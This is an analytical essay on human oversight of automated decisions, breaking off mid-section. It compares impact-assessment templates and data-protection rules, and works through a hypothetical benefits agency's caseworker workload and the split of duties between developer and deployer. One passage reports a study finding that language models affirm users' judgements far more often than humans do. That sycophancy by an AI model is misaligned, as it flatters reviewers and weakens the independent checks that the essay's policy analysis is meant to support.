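New Zealand's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* (data.govt.nz, 2023), which the national statistics office prepared for government agencies, has "Governance and human oversight" as the fourth of its twelve parts. An agency first completes a short threshold assessment to see whether it needs the full questionnaire. The guide says an agency would need it for a machine learning score that helps a department determine who is eligible for benefits, for example. An agency that answers "unsure" to any threshold question should also complete the full version. This is a better rule than Canada's instruction to choose the lowest score when the answer is unknown.

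The New Zealand process ends in a report to the agency's decision-makers, and the guide warns them that completing the process does not make an algorithm acceptable. Its main weakness is that agencies can pick the parts that suit them. The process supports the country's Algorithm Charter, a set of public commitments that includes human oversight. Under that commitment, agencies must name a contact for questions from the public, provide a way to challenge decisions, and explain the role humans play. These measures help a claimant who has already been refused, but they do little to establish whether the caseworker had the authority or the time to prevent the refusal.

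The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a non-binding method called HUDERIA in 2024. An organisation using it analyses the system's context, consults the people the system may affect, assesses the impacts and draws up a plan to mitigate them. The plan could include human review as a mitigation measure, much as the benefits agency's risk table did.

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is aimed mainly at public authorities. It divides the assessment into five phases and includes a questionnaire. ECNL considers it dangerous to reduce the FRIA to a checklist and wants it to "inform deployment decisions, not merely justify them after the fact". Timing matters a great deal for oversight because an agency that discovers before signing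 a contract that it has too few caseworkers can hire more or decide against the system. If it discovers this a week before launch, it will be tempted to deal with the shortage through careful wording in the assessment.

### What the law and the forms cover

An outsider could learn most of what they need to know about a reviewer's position from information on six subjects. The table compares the AI Act's duties with what three assessments specifically require an organisation to report, though organisations can volunteer more in any of the three assessments.

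| Subject | Duty in Articles 14 and 26 | FRIA contents in Article 27 | ICO form | Canada's questionnaire (2025 wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Deployer assigns people to oversee the system | Part of the description of oversight measures | Not specified | Yes |
| Authority | Reviewers have the necessary authority and can override or stop the system | Not specified | Not specified | In part: who the decision-maker is and whether overrides are logged |
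| Training | Reviewers have the necessary competence and training | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Time or caseload | Not specified, though "support" might include it | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| Automation bias | Reviewers can remain aware of it | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, as a subject of training |
| Proof of effect | No test of reviewers specified | Not specified | Not specified | No |

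Two earlier articles of the Act are much more specific about oversight than Article 27, whose list omits most of what they contain. The Commission's template could restore some of this detail by asking how the deployer meets Article 26. It would be harder for the template to cover the time available for oversight and proof that oversight works, because the Act's oversight provisions mention neither.

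### The benefits agency answers twice

Suppose the agency is in an EU country and has to describe its oversight for a FRIA. It could write this:

> Human oversight is central to our use of the system. In line with the instructions for use, an experienced caseworker reviews every flagged claim before a refusal goes out. Caseworkers have received appropriate training, are aware of the risk of automation bias and have full authority to override the system. Management monitors the arrangements on an ongoing basis and will take corrective action where necessary.

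This answer arguably satisfies the wording of Article 27, because it describes oversight measures and mentions the instructions. It also touches on four of the six subjects in the table, and every sentence in it may be true. But the agency could submit the same paragraph whether it had four caseworkers or forty. An inspector would also have trouble finding anything in the agency's records that contradicted it, since a training register, for example, cannot show that training was not "appropriate".

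Here is a second answer for the same model:

> Nine caseworkers review flagged claims. The system cannot send a refusal until a caseworker has opened the file and entered a written reason. Each caseworker reviews at most 14 claims a day, and claims above that limit wait. Any caseworker can reject a flag without a manager's approval. The duty manager can switch the model off. All nine caseworkers have completed a two-day course that included 20 claims the model had wrongly flagged. In a two-week trial, a review took 25 minutes on average. We placed 40 known errors among the real cases, and caseworkers caught 32. We withdrew the other eight before any letter went out. We will repeat the test every three months. If caseworkers miss more than 10 of 40, the head of operations will suspend the model until we have found the cause.

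An inspector can compare this answer with the staff rota, system logs, course register and trial results. If the logs show 30 reviews per caseworker per day, the answer is false.

Writing it also changed the agency's plans. At 25 minutes each, 600 claims take 250 hours a week. A caseworker who reviews claims for six hours a day does 30 hours a week, so the agency needs nine caseworkers instead of the four it started with. At 14 claims a day each, the nine can review 630 claims a week, so they can still get through all 600 if one of them is ill for two days. The limit means claimants will wait longer if the model flags more claims than expected, but the agency can see this and decide whether to accept it.

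Yet the second answer looks worse because it shows that caseworkers missed a fifth of the known errors. If 60 flags a week are wrong and caseworkers perform as they did in the trial, about 12 eligible claimants will be refused every week. The first answer includes no figure for missed errors, although that agency's reviewers probably do no better. A busy official who reads both is likely to have more questions for the agency that measured its reviewers.

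### Open questions and fluent answers

There is a good case for letting organisations answer in their own words. Article 27 covers a benefits office, a public hospital and a bank's lending department, and the right safeguards differ between them. Minutes per case is a sensible measure for a caseworker who reads files, but it would mean little for an analyst who studies a month's decisions and has the flagging threshold changed. A fixed option such as Canada's "partial automation" can hide such differences, whereas a text box lets an organisation explain them and admit what it has not yet settled.

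An open question favours people who write well about oversight, who may not be the people who do it well. A small town with careful caseworkers but nobody to draft documents may submit three clumsy lines. A large agency with a compliance department can submit the first answer above, and anyone can now generate that paragraph with a language model in seconds. The procedure does not correct for this. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), published by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the completed template.

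Fixed questions alone would not solve this. The Canadian employment department had a fixed questionnaire and still pasted one paragraph under several different ratings. A better solution would be to keep the text box and also ask for a few facts: how many people review, how many cases each of them handles in a day, how long a review takes, what share of known errors they catch, and what result would make the deployer stop using the system. If one of these doesn't apply, the deployer could explain why. A deployer with no figure for errors caught would have to write "not measured", which would also be useful for the regulator to know.

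The AI Office may not have the power to require all of this. Under Article 27, the template is meant to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner", and a deployer could object that a questionnaire cannot add duties that are not in the article. The template can probably require staff numbers and caseloads, since it is hard to describe how an agency implements a review without them. A test of reviewers goes beyond that description and might have to remain optional.

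The planned trial of the draft could show how much these facts would add. The AI Office could give the completed oversight answers to officials who don't know the deployers and ask them which deployers have enough reviewers for their caseload. If the officials can't tell, the AI Office will have time to change the question before deployers have to answer it in December 2027.

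## What a reviewer needs before the review counts as meaningful

A weak description of oversight in a FRIA may lead to difficult questions from the deployer's regulator. Weak oversight itself has a more definite consequence under data protection law, which treats a decision as automated if a person's part in it is only a formality. The organisation may then have had no right to make the decision by automated means.

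### Why token review does not count

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation must have safeguards, which usually include a way to ask for a human to intervene.

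Having an employee click "confirm" at the end does not stop a decision from being "solely" automated. Joint guidelines from the European data protection authorities state that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), quotes this line in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation draft of its own guidance.

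In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. According to a paper from the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the court ruled that Article 22 applies when the decision on someone's application depends mainly on an automatically generated probability score, even if a human takes the final decision. So when an employee signs a refusal, the bank still has to consider how much the score determined the employee's decision.

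In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The AP also found that Uber had not properly informed drivers. Uber said it would appeal.

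Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, points out that human review has two roles in data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a compliance task in its own right, for example when someone challenges an automated decision. A caseworker who reads a claimant's complaint after a refusal is doing the second job. She may correct a mistake, but the original refusal was still automated.

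### Three tests

The AP published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Its questions for organisations fall under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The consultation draft states that it is not a checklist, because not every question suits every process. The guidance therefore gives organisations useful questions to consider but no threshold for deciding whether human intervention is meaningful.

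The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling (using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour). It also lets ministers specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

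The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026) proposes five criteria. The draft will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

California's privacy regulations for businesses define human involvement by three requirements, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. The reviewer must understand the technology's output well enough to use it, analyse it together with anything else that is relevant, and have the power to reach or alter the decision on that basis. A decision that falls short on any of the three counts as made without human involvement.

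| Condition | Dutch consultation draft | ICO draft guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A section on authority; asks how reviewers can go against the algorithm | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Competence | Sections on competence and training | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
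| Information | All relevant factors, including some the algorithm lacks | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
| Independence | Sections on automation bias, routine and the order of data | Involvement must be active, and reliance on profiling matters | Analysis required, independence not mentioned |
| Time | Sections on timing and workload | Before the decision applies; no minimum length | Not specified |

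California's privacy agency, the CPPA, explains that notices, opt-outs and access rights apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement. Making decisions this way also requires a risk assessment. A business that judges its reviewers good enough to meet California's definition of human involvement therefore doesn't owe an assessment on that ground. It can avoid one with a description of its reviewers similar to the description of caseworkers that the benefits agency had to include in its assessment, though other kinds of processing may still require the business to do one.

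A human presence is therefore only weak evidence of meaningful review. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, took this position in September 2026 in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Tom Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

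The committee's report contains 20 recommendations, including a dedicated AI Bill (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The government made no commitments by its deadline to respond, as the campaign group Privacy International notes, so the committee's standard remains advice.

### Authority to change the outcome

Authority is the easiest of the five conditions to satisfy on paper. California requires the person who analyzes the output to have the authority to change the decision. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review therefore expect relatively senior employees to do this work. That might create a new problem, since a head of department can reverse any refusal but is unlikely to read 30 files a day.

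A written delegation of powers shows that caseworkers have the authority to override the AI, and a log of overrides that stood, with the grade of the person who made each one, shows that they use it. By 2019 the ICO was advising that reviewers should feel confident that nobody will penalise them for an override, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019). Interviews with caseworkers might show whether they have this confidence, which a job description can't.

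An organisation can also give reviewers the power to change a decision but make that power tedious to use. Suppose a caseworker can accept a flag with one click but has to write half a page to reject it. She has full authority to alter the decision, but when she is tired or rushed she will probably accept the flag. Asking for a short reason whether she accepts or rejects it would remove the imbalance.

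Pressure from management can have the same effect. The Dutch draft gives the example of an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers and instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The reviewers can still approve any individual claim.

### Competence

The ICO's wording is the most demanding because it requires a reviewer to understand the system's limitations and risks as well as its output. But neither the ICO's criterion nor California's mentions the subject matter of the decision, so a reviewer could know the model thoroughly but very little about, for example, housing benefit.

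Training also has limits, because even a well-trained caseworker may be unable to tell why the model flagged a claim. As the Dutch draft explains, a person can follow a system that applies fixed rules, but in machine learning the computer works out the link between input and output itself. The ICO similarly says that reviewers often find profiling hard to explain or challenge.

Organisations usually offer course records as evidence of competence. A recruitment case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows how little these records can prove. Software rates job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that these rejections are solely automated.

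That employer could have produced a good training record, but it would have learned more by showing the manager some past applications that the software had mistakenly scored low and asking what was wrong with the scores.

### Access to the relevant information

The tests differ on what information a reviewer should consider. Under the ICO's draft, it is the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based. Read literally, a caseworker who sees exactly the data the model used could meet this test. California's test adds any other relevant information. The Dutch draft goes furthest, because a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether further facts matter.

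A reviewer needs context that the algorithm lacks. For example, an algorithm might treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma. It might draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. Or it might mark a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, when the reviewer can see that the employee had a dentist's appointment.

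The Dutch position seems better, because a reviewer who has only the model's inputs can notice errors in how the model used them but can't tell when the decisive fact was missing. But the AP acknowledges that organisations should not collect more personal data than they need, that people may find extra questions distressing, and that reviewers bring their own prejudices to whatever they read.

Screenshots can show what a caseworker is able to see, and system logs can show whether she opened it. The logs matter more, because an organisation can truthfully write that reviewers have access to the full file when hardly anyone reads it. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study had a copy of every candidate's answers, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

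### Independence from the system's suggestion

The Joint Committee's standard centres on independence, but the tests define this condition less precisely than any other. California's definition doesn't mention it. The ICO's draft requires involvement to be "active and not just a token gesture", which describes the result without explaining how to achieve it. The Dutch draft is more practical, with sections on automation bias, routine and the order in which reviewers see data.

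The order matters because a suggestion can weaken a judgement that the reviewer has already formed for good reasons. In an example from the draft, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer's impression comes from experience and is hard to put into words, while the score looks precise, so the interviewer begins to doubt the impression.

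One remedy is for caseworkers to read the file and record a provisional view before they see the flag. This takes longer, but it leaves a record of how often they changed their minds and in which direction. Without that record, an organisation can state in its assessment that staff are instructed to treat the flag as "one factor among several" but not know whether they do.

In 2019 the ICO suggested another source of evidence: monitoring reports that identify reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Their decisions may in effect be solely automated. Agreement rates alone aren't enough to identify these reviewers. If 540 of the benefits agency's 600 weekly flags are right, a perfect caseworker agrees with 540 of them, and so does one who rejects 60 at random. The agency can tell the two apart by testing them with deliberately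 wrong suggestions.

### Time

The tests cover when a review happens in more detail than how long it lasts. The ICO's draft requires the reviewer to be involved before the organisation applies the decision and while it can still change. People who design the system don't count, because they finish their work long before anyone makes a decision about a particular claimant.

Neither the ICO's criteria nor California's definition sets a minimum length for a review. The AP's announcement of the final guidance, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), mentions that time pressure can affect the outcome. A fixed number of minutes would be a poor legal rule, since a caseworker may need two minutes for a duplicate claim and an hour for a disputed tenancy.

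Still, an organisation can work out its own figure. The benefits agency's four caseworkers have 150 working hours a week between them. At 25 minutes per review, the average in the agency's trial, they can properly review 360 of the 600 flagged claims and have no time for the other 240. If they sign those off without reviewing them, the average time per claim is 15 minutes, and a manager who looks only at the average will see nothing wrong.

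The distribution of review times would reveal the problem. The distribution also matters legally, because the ICO expects reviewers to apply its criteria every time they make a decision about a person. In its recruitment findings, the ICO said that a successful candidate could get a human decision and a rejected candidate an automated one within the same hiring process. At the agency, 240 claimants a week would get an automated decision, like the rejected candidate.

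### The people around the reviewer

All five conditions describe one reviewer working with one system. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that they leave out much of what makes oversight work, because professionals develop their judgement through dealings with other people. The quality of their oversight therefore depends on their relations with colleagues, the system's developers and the people their decisions affect.

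Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who find that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law comes from networks of social interaction. An AI system can weaken these networks. Its scores look certain, so a caseworker who would once have asked a colleague about a strange claim may no longer do so. Language models may make this worse, because they tend to agree with their users. Banks cites a study in which leading models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did.

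Developers also need contact with the caseworkers who review the model's output. If caseworkers notice that the model keeps wrongly flagging people with irregular wages, someone has to tell the company that built it, and someone there has to listen. Otherwise the caseworkers will keep correcting the same mistake or eventually stop noticing it.

Crick cites work by Johann Laux on how competence, information, incentives and organisational capacity determine whether oversight is substantive or ceremonial. Managers set the incentives. Crick also includes the claimant among the humans who matter. A claimant who knows that a model flagged the claim, and why, can send in the missing payslip. The Joint Committee warns that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. Claimants who are unaware can't know to supply the fact that the reviewer lacks.

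The relational account is an argument from research on expertise, and Banks does not test whether closer relations lead reviewers to catch more errors. Colleagues can also teach each other bad habits. If three experienced caseworkers click through the flags, the fourth will learn to do it too. A court would also find it hard to decide whether an office's working relationships are good enough.

But the account does explain why a reviewer can meet every condition on paper and still miss errors that colleagues who talk to each other would catch. It also suggests evidence that assessors could ask for, such as whether caseworkers discuss doubtful flags together and what the developer last changed in response to their reports.

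### The benefits agency under each test

The agency's model evaluates people's claims, and its refusals have a legal effect, so meaningful review depends on the caseworkers. California's rules would not apply to a public agency, but their definition is useful for comparison.

Suppose caseworkers can see only the income data that the model used, and a claimant's landlord has written to correct the rent. Under the Dutch draft, a review that cannot take the letter into account may not be meaningful. It would fail California's definition because the letter is relevant information, but it could pass under a literal reading of the ICO's criterion. The agency could avoid this dispute by showing caseworkers the whole file.

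Next, suppose the agency puts its caseworkers on the loop, so that each refusal letter goes out after two days unless someone stops it. Under the ICO's draft, every letter that nobody opens is a solely automated decision. Spot checks are useful for measuring the model's error rate, but the decisions that go unchecked are still solely automated. The same UK Act has a looser test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human the opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The two-day letter would not count as entirely automated under that test, even if no caseworker ever opened the queue.

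The consequences of failure also differ. If 240 refusals a week are solely automated, a UK agency can still make them lawfully if it tells claimants about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO lets organisations choose between real human involvement and these safeguards. For an agency that can't afford more caseworkers, openly automating some decisions may be more honest than pretending to review them all. The agency has less choice if the model uses health data, as it might for disabled claimants. It would then need either explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision.

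In an EU country, the agency would normally need a law that permits the automated refusals. But according to Tweede Kamer (2025), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch lower house, the AP advised that the Dutch tax, benefits and customs offices may select cases automatically without a specific law, subject to conditions. They may use the selection only to decide whether to take steps such as asking questions or gathering information, and any consequences must wait for meaningful human handling.

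The agency could adopt this by having the model flag claims "for checking" instead of "for refusal". The new label would help if caseworkers then started from the claimant's file and looked for reasons to pay as well as to refuse. If they kept refusing claims mainly because of the flag, the reasoning in SCHUFA would probably still apply.

In the same advice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) asked organisations to make compliance with Article 22 an integral part of their data protection impact assessment. The benefits agency's assessment had only one sentence about the caseworker's review. To meet this request, the agency would have to state how many of the 600 claims a caseworker has time to read.

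## How oversight duties are divided between developers and deployers

The benefits agency chooses who reviews the model's flags, how much training they get and how many flags each of them handles in a day. It can also count its caseworkers and work out how many claims they have time to read. The developer designed the screen as well as the model, so it decides whether the claimant's file appears next to the flag and whether the reject button stops the letter.

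When a caseworker misses an AI system's wrong flag, the cause may lie with the developer or with the agency using the system, and each fills in its own assessment. The developer can truthfully write that its customers' trained staff will check the output, and the agency that its staff will use the oversight features the developer supplied. Each answer depends on work the other party may not have done.

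### Duty and control in the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the developer must build a system that people can oversee and identify any oversight measures the deployer should carry out, while the deployer must assign people to oversee it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, compare this division with the factors that psychologists believe cause automation bias. The developer controls some of these factors, such as the interface and instructions, while the deployer controls others, including workload, training and the working environment. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the article addressed to developers. Developers must therefore help caseworkers stay aware of a bias that arises partly from workloads and other conditions set by the deployer.

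Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty to address automation bias wherever they control its causes. They base this on reading the article on developers' duties together with the deployer's duty to assign competent, trained reviewers. Their reading is plausible, but a deployer can object that the article on deployers' duties never mentions automation bias.

The division of duties also affects what developers have reason to build. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that developers will treat awareness as mere notification and add only a paragraph to the manual. They write that developers may also be tempted to do the opposite and have the system express doubt about its outputs, so that reviewers correct too much. Putting a banner reading "this flag may be wrong" on all 600 claims would cost the developer almost nothing, but the agency would pay for the ineligible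 claims that caseworkers then let through.

### What the standards bodies ask

Standards could specify who does what, but the general ones largely leave this to each organisation. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, gives guidance on AI impact assessments. The British edition, BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is for organisations "developing, providing or using AI systems", so the developer and the agency could both follow it. Its contents list places a clause on "allocating responsibilities" in the part on how to run an assessment, after timing and scope. No heading mentions human oversight, though the subject could come up under "measures to address harms and benefits" or in the example template at the back.

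ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's policies and procedures for managing AI, and requires the organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. In early 2026 the European standards bodies were considering whether to adopt it directly, but ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) notes that it is not meant to be a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Developers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A 42001 certificate would not give them that presumption.

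The main American document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary. It recommends that organisations define who is responsible for oversight, and document and assess their oversight processes. NIST is revising it, and the changes the White House requested in July 2025 include removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which have little bearing on reviewers. A developer and a deployer could each follow all three documents without ever exchanging information.

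Two further documents deal with human oversight itself. ISO/IEC 42105, draft guidance for all types of organisation, was on ballot until 19 February 2026. The European draft, prEN 18229-3, is more important for the AI Act. In February 2026 oversight still shared a draft with logging and transparency, and VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) reported a plan to harmonise the resulting standard. Oversight now has its own draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

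The text could still change substantially. A related draft on quality management fell short of the required votes in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, though that standard has since been published. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has issued its own guideline on human oversight.

DIN's public contents list has headings for "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict" and "testing for automation bias". These are promising because the Act's oversight articles mention neither caseloads nor tests of reviewers. Another part covers measures that the deployer carries out and includes a clause on "limitations on residual risk". That heading suggests that a developer may not be able to pass every remaining risk to its customer by noting it in the manual.

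But the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the scope in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A developer can't hire caseworkers for the agency, but it could state in the instructions for use that nobody should review more than 14 flags a day, and the Act obliges deployers to follow those instructions. However, the developer has a commercial reason to leave the limit out, because an agency that hopes to save staff time may prefer a rival product without one.

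### Microsoft's template and standard

A developer often has to plan oversight for customers it has not met yet. Microsoft (2022) addresses this in its Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template, which it published for other organisations to use. A product team completes the template, usually while still defining the product, and needs approval before development starts. For each intended use, the team identifies who will run, fix, oversee and control the system after deployment, and lists their duties.

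The team also picks one of five roles for humans, ranging from one where people handle only the problems the system flags to one where the system waits for a person's approval. In a separate option, the system goes ahead unless a reviewer intervenes, so the template distinguishes a person on the loop from a person in the loop.

Microsoft's template has no field for the number of reviewers, their caseload or the time they need. The closest question is about the deployment environment, and its description of a complex environment includes the phrase "time and attention may be at a premium". A team can tick that description without explaining how reviewers will cope.

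The detailed requirements are in the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft (2022) released in the same month. Goal A5, on human oversight and control, applies to all of the company's AI systems. The team has to:

1. name the people responsible for oversight and record their duties;
2. identify what those people need in order to understand the system's intended uses, interact with it, interpret its behaviour, know when and how to override or interrupt it, and stay aware of automation bias;
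3. design those features and materials;
4. choose a method and metrics for evaluating whether people can carry out each oversight function "in realistic conditions of system use";
5. set release criteria, run the evaluation on a near-release version and document the results;
6. if the system misses the criteria, agree a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it.

Goal A5 of the Microsoft standard requires more than the ICO form, Canada's questionnaire or Article 27, because the team must test oversight as well as describe it. Realistic test conditions should include a realistic caseload. If the test fails, the team makes a plan, but the goal itself doesn't stop the product from shipping in the meantime. Goal A5 also doesn't require the team to repeat the test after release, though another goal in the standard has teams decide how often to re-evaluate whether decision-makers can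 interpret the system's output.

The exceptions matter most for the division of duties. When Microsoft does not control the interface, the team only has to give guidance to whoever does. When someone else is responsible for oversight, the team only has to give them guidance on the evaluation. Tests would be most realistic in the customer's office, but there the team only has to give advice and doesn't have to find out whether the customer followed it.

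Microsoft has asked more of a deployer in at least one case. Its *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a request for a system that might misidentify people and lead to their being detained. Microsoft agreed to support a proof of concept with safeguards for human control and a feedback loop with the customer. It also wanted the customer to train its staff and to come back to Microsoft before going beyond the agreed uses. A developer with enough bargaining power can make the deployer's share of oversight a condition of its help, but a small company selling to a national benefits agency may find that harder.

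### Templates that ask about volume

Smaller publishers also offer templates for deployers. These templates have no official standing, but two of them show how much the placement of a question can matter. The *AI Impact Assessment Template* from Aona, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI use, is more detailed about oversight than many official forms. It has fields for the size of the review team, the training and information reviewers get, their authority to override, and how to pause the system. It also includes a question about which documents the developer has supplied.

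The benefits agency would enter the number of decisions in Section A ("about 2,600 flags a month") and the size of the review team in Section E ("four caseworkers"), but no field requires anyone to calculate the number of flags per caseworker. The security lead is the only specialist listed in the sign-off table as a reviewer of the oversight section, and may know little about how long it takes to read a benefit claim. An accountable executive makes the final decision.

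A worksheet in AI Council Toolkit's *Human Oversight* has a row for the expected volume of decisions, followed by a row with the question "Can the overseer realistically review this volume?" The other templates omit this question. The agency could still answer "yes" without calculating whether the overseer has enough time, since the worksheet doesn't require a figure for minutes per case. But the "yes" would appear directly under the figure of 600 a week, where an auditor could easily challenge it.

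Template designers have seldom published evidence that their forms work. In one early attempt, *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs revised a template over several rounds with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. The final version had sections on the system's use, risks, mitigation, benefits and governance. It covered how the system is monitored and which teams oversee it at different stages.

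They then filled in the template for an app that supports meetings and showed the report to eight practitioners and five compliance experts. The participants rated it more complete than a generic report about the same app. The study measured what readers thought of a document, so it can't show whether the template led to better oversight. The eight practitioners also match eight people who had helped design the template in published age, gender, specialism and role, so they may have been rating their own work.

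Bogucka and colleagues recruited practitioners who were researchers, engineers, managers and designers, but did not report recruiting anyone whose job was to review an AI system's outputs case by case. Someone in that job might have pointed out that the template needed a line for caseload.

### The benefits agency's two forms

Suppose the company that built the housing benefit model uses Microsoft's template. Its product team lists "the customer's caseworkers" as responsible for oversight, with the duty to "review flags and override errors". The team selects the option in which the system takes no action until a person approves it. Before release, a few former caseworkers test the screen. They handle 14 flags a day, at 25 minutes each, and reject eight in ten of the incorrect flags. The team considers this good enough, and the manual advises customers to allow "sufficient time for review".

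The agency's project manager reads in the manual that the product supports human oversight. She then reuses the sentence she wrote for the agency's first form about the caseworker's review.

Both forms are truthful, and both organisations could pass an audit of their own paperwork. The problem only becomes visible when the developer's test and the agency's office appear side by side:

| | Developer's test | Agency's office |
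|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Former caseworkers, chosen for the test | Four current caseworkers |
| Flags per reviewer per day | 14 | 30 |
| Time per flag | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wrong flags rejected | 8 in 10 | Not measured |

The developer's template has no field for the customer's caseload, and the agency's has no field for the conditions under which the developer tested the screen, so neither form compares the two. The agency is relying on a test result that its own caseworkers may be unable to repeat.

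The gap can grow after launch. Suppose the developer releases an update that flags 900 claims a week, which leaves caseworkers 10 minutes per flag. The developer revises its assessment for the new release, but the assessment has no entry for caseload. Nobody at the agency reopens its form, because the sentence about the caseworker is still true.

The two forms also don't name the person who will tell the developer about errors that caseworkers keep finding. The developer assumes in its form that customers will report faults, and the agency assumes in its own that the supplier maintains the model.

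The two organisations could solve much of this with one shared page. The developer would enter its test conditions, the agency would enter its own figures next to them, and whoever changed a figure would have to notify the other. The agency needs the 25-minute figure to tell whether four caseworkers are enough, even if a developer worries that it will put buyers off. Without it, the agency will probably find out from claimants' complaints.

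### Who takes the blame

Suppose a caseworker confirms a wrong flag after four minutes and a family loses its home. The system log shows her name and when she pressed "confirm", but not who designed her screen or released the update that raised the number of flags. The head of operations signed off on the staffing level, but that signature is in a pre-launch assessment.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the caseworker's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technological system instead of the person.

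One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people attributed to operator error. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators thought this meant that a relief valve had closed. It meant only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, which was stuck open. The operators misread the plant partly because of what the panel's designers had chosen to show them.

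Assessment templates can make this kind of blame more likely. When the developer lists the agency's caseworkers as responsible for oversight and the agency lists them as its safeguard, both have put in writing that the caseworkers are responsible for catching errors. The employees who checked Australia's Robodebt notices were in a similar position. The layout of a form may also affect who gets the blame. Bogucka and colleagues cite user studies of three assessment templates in which students played roles in an organisation, and the template's design influenced whom they considered responsible for potential harm.

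There are serious reasons to require a named person. Without one, responsibility can spread across so many people that nobody is accountable, and a claimant has no one to ask for an explanation. A manager who must sign for the staffing level has a personal reason to check it first or refuse to sign. Accountability may also affect the review itself, since Laux and Ruschemeier list reviewers' accountability for outcomes among the factors linked to automation bias.

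Elish's argument is strongest against naming people who lack control, so the forms should name people who have it. The agency's form should name the head of operations as responsible for the caseload, and the developer's form should name whoever approves the screen and each update. Whether the caseworker should answer for a missed error depends on what she was free to do. If she could have left the claim until the next day, it is fair to ask her why she confirmed it without reading the file. If her manager required all 30 claims by five o'clock, the manager should have to explain the error instead.

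## How often reviewers catch a system's errors

A caseworker who reviews a model's flags can accept a wrong flag or reject a correct one. Discussions of automation bias concentrate on the first mistake, but both add to an agency's wrong decisions. A more suspicious caseworker may accept fewer wrong flags only by rejecting more correct ones.

### When review reduces errors

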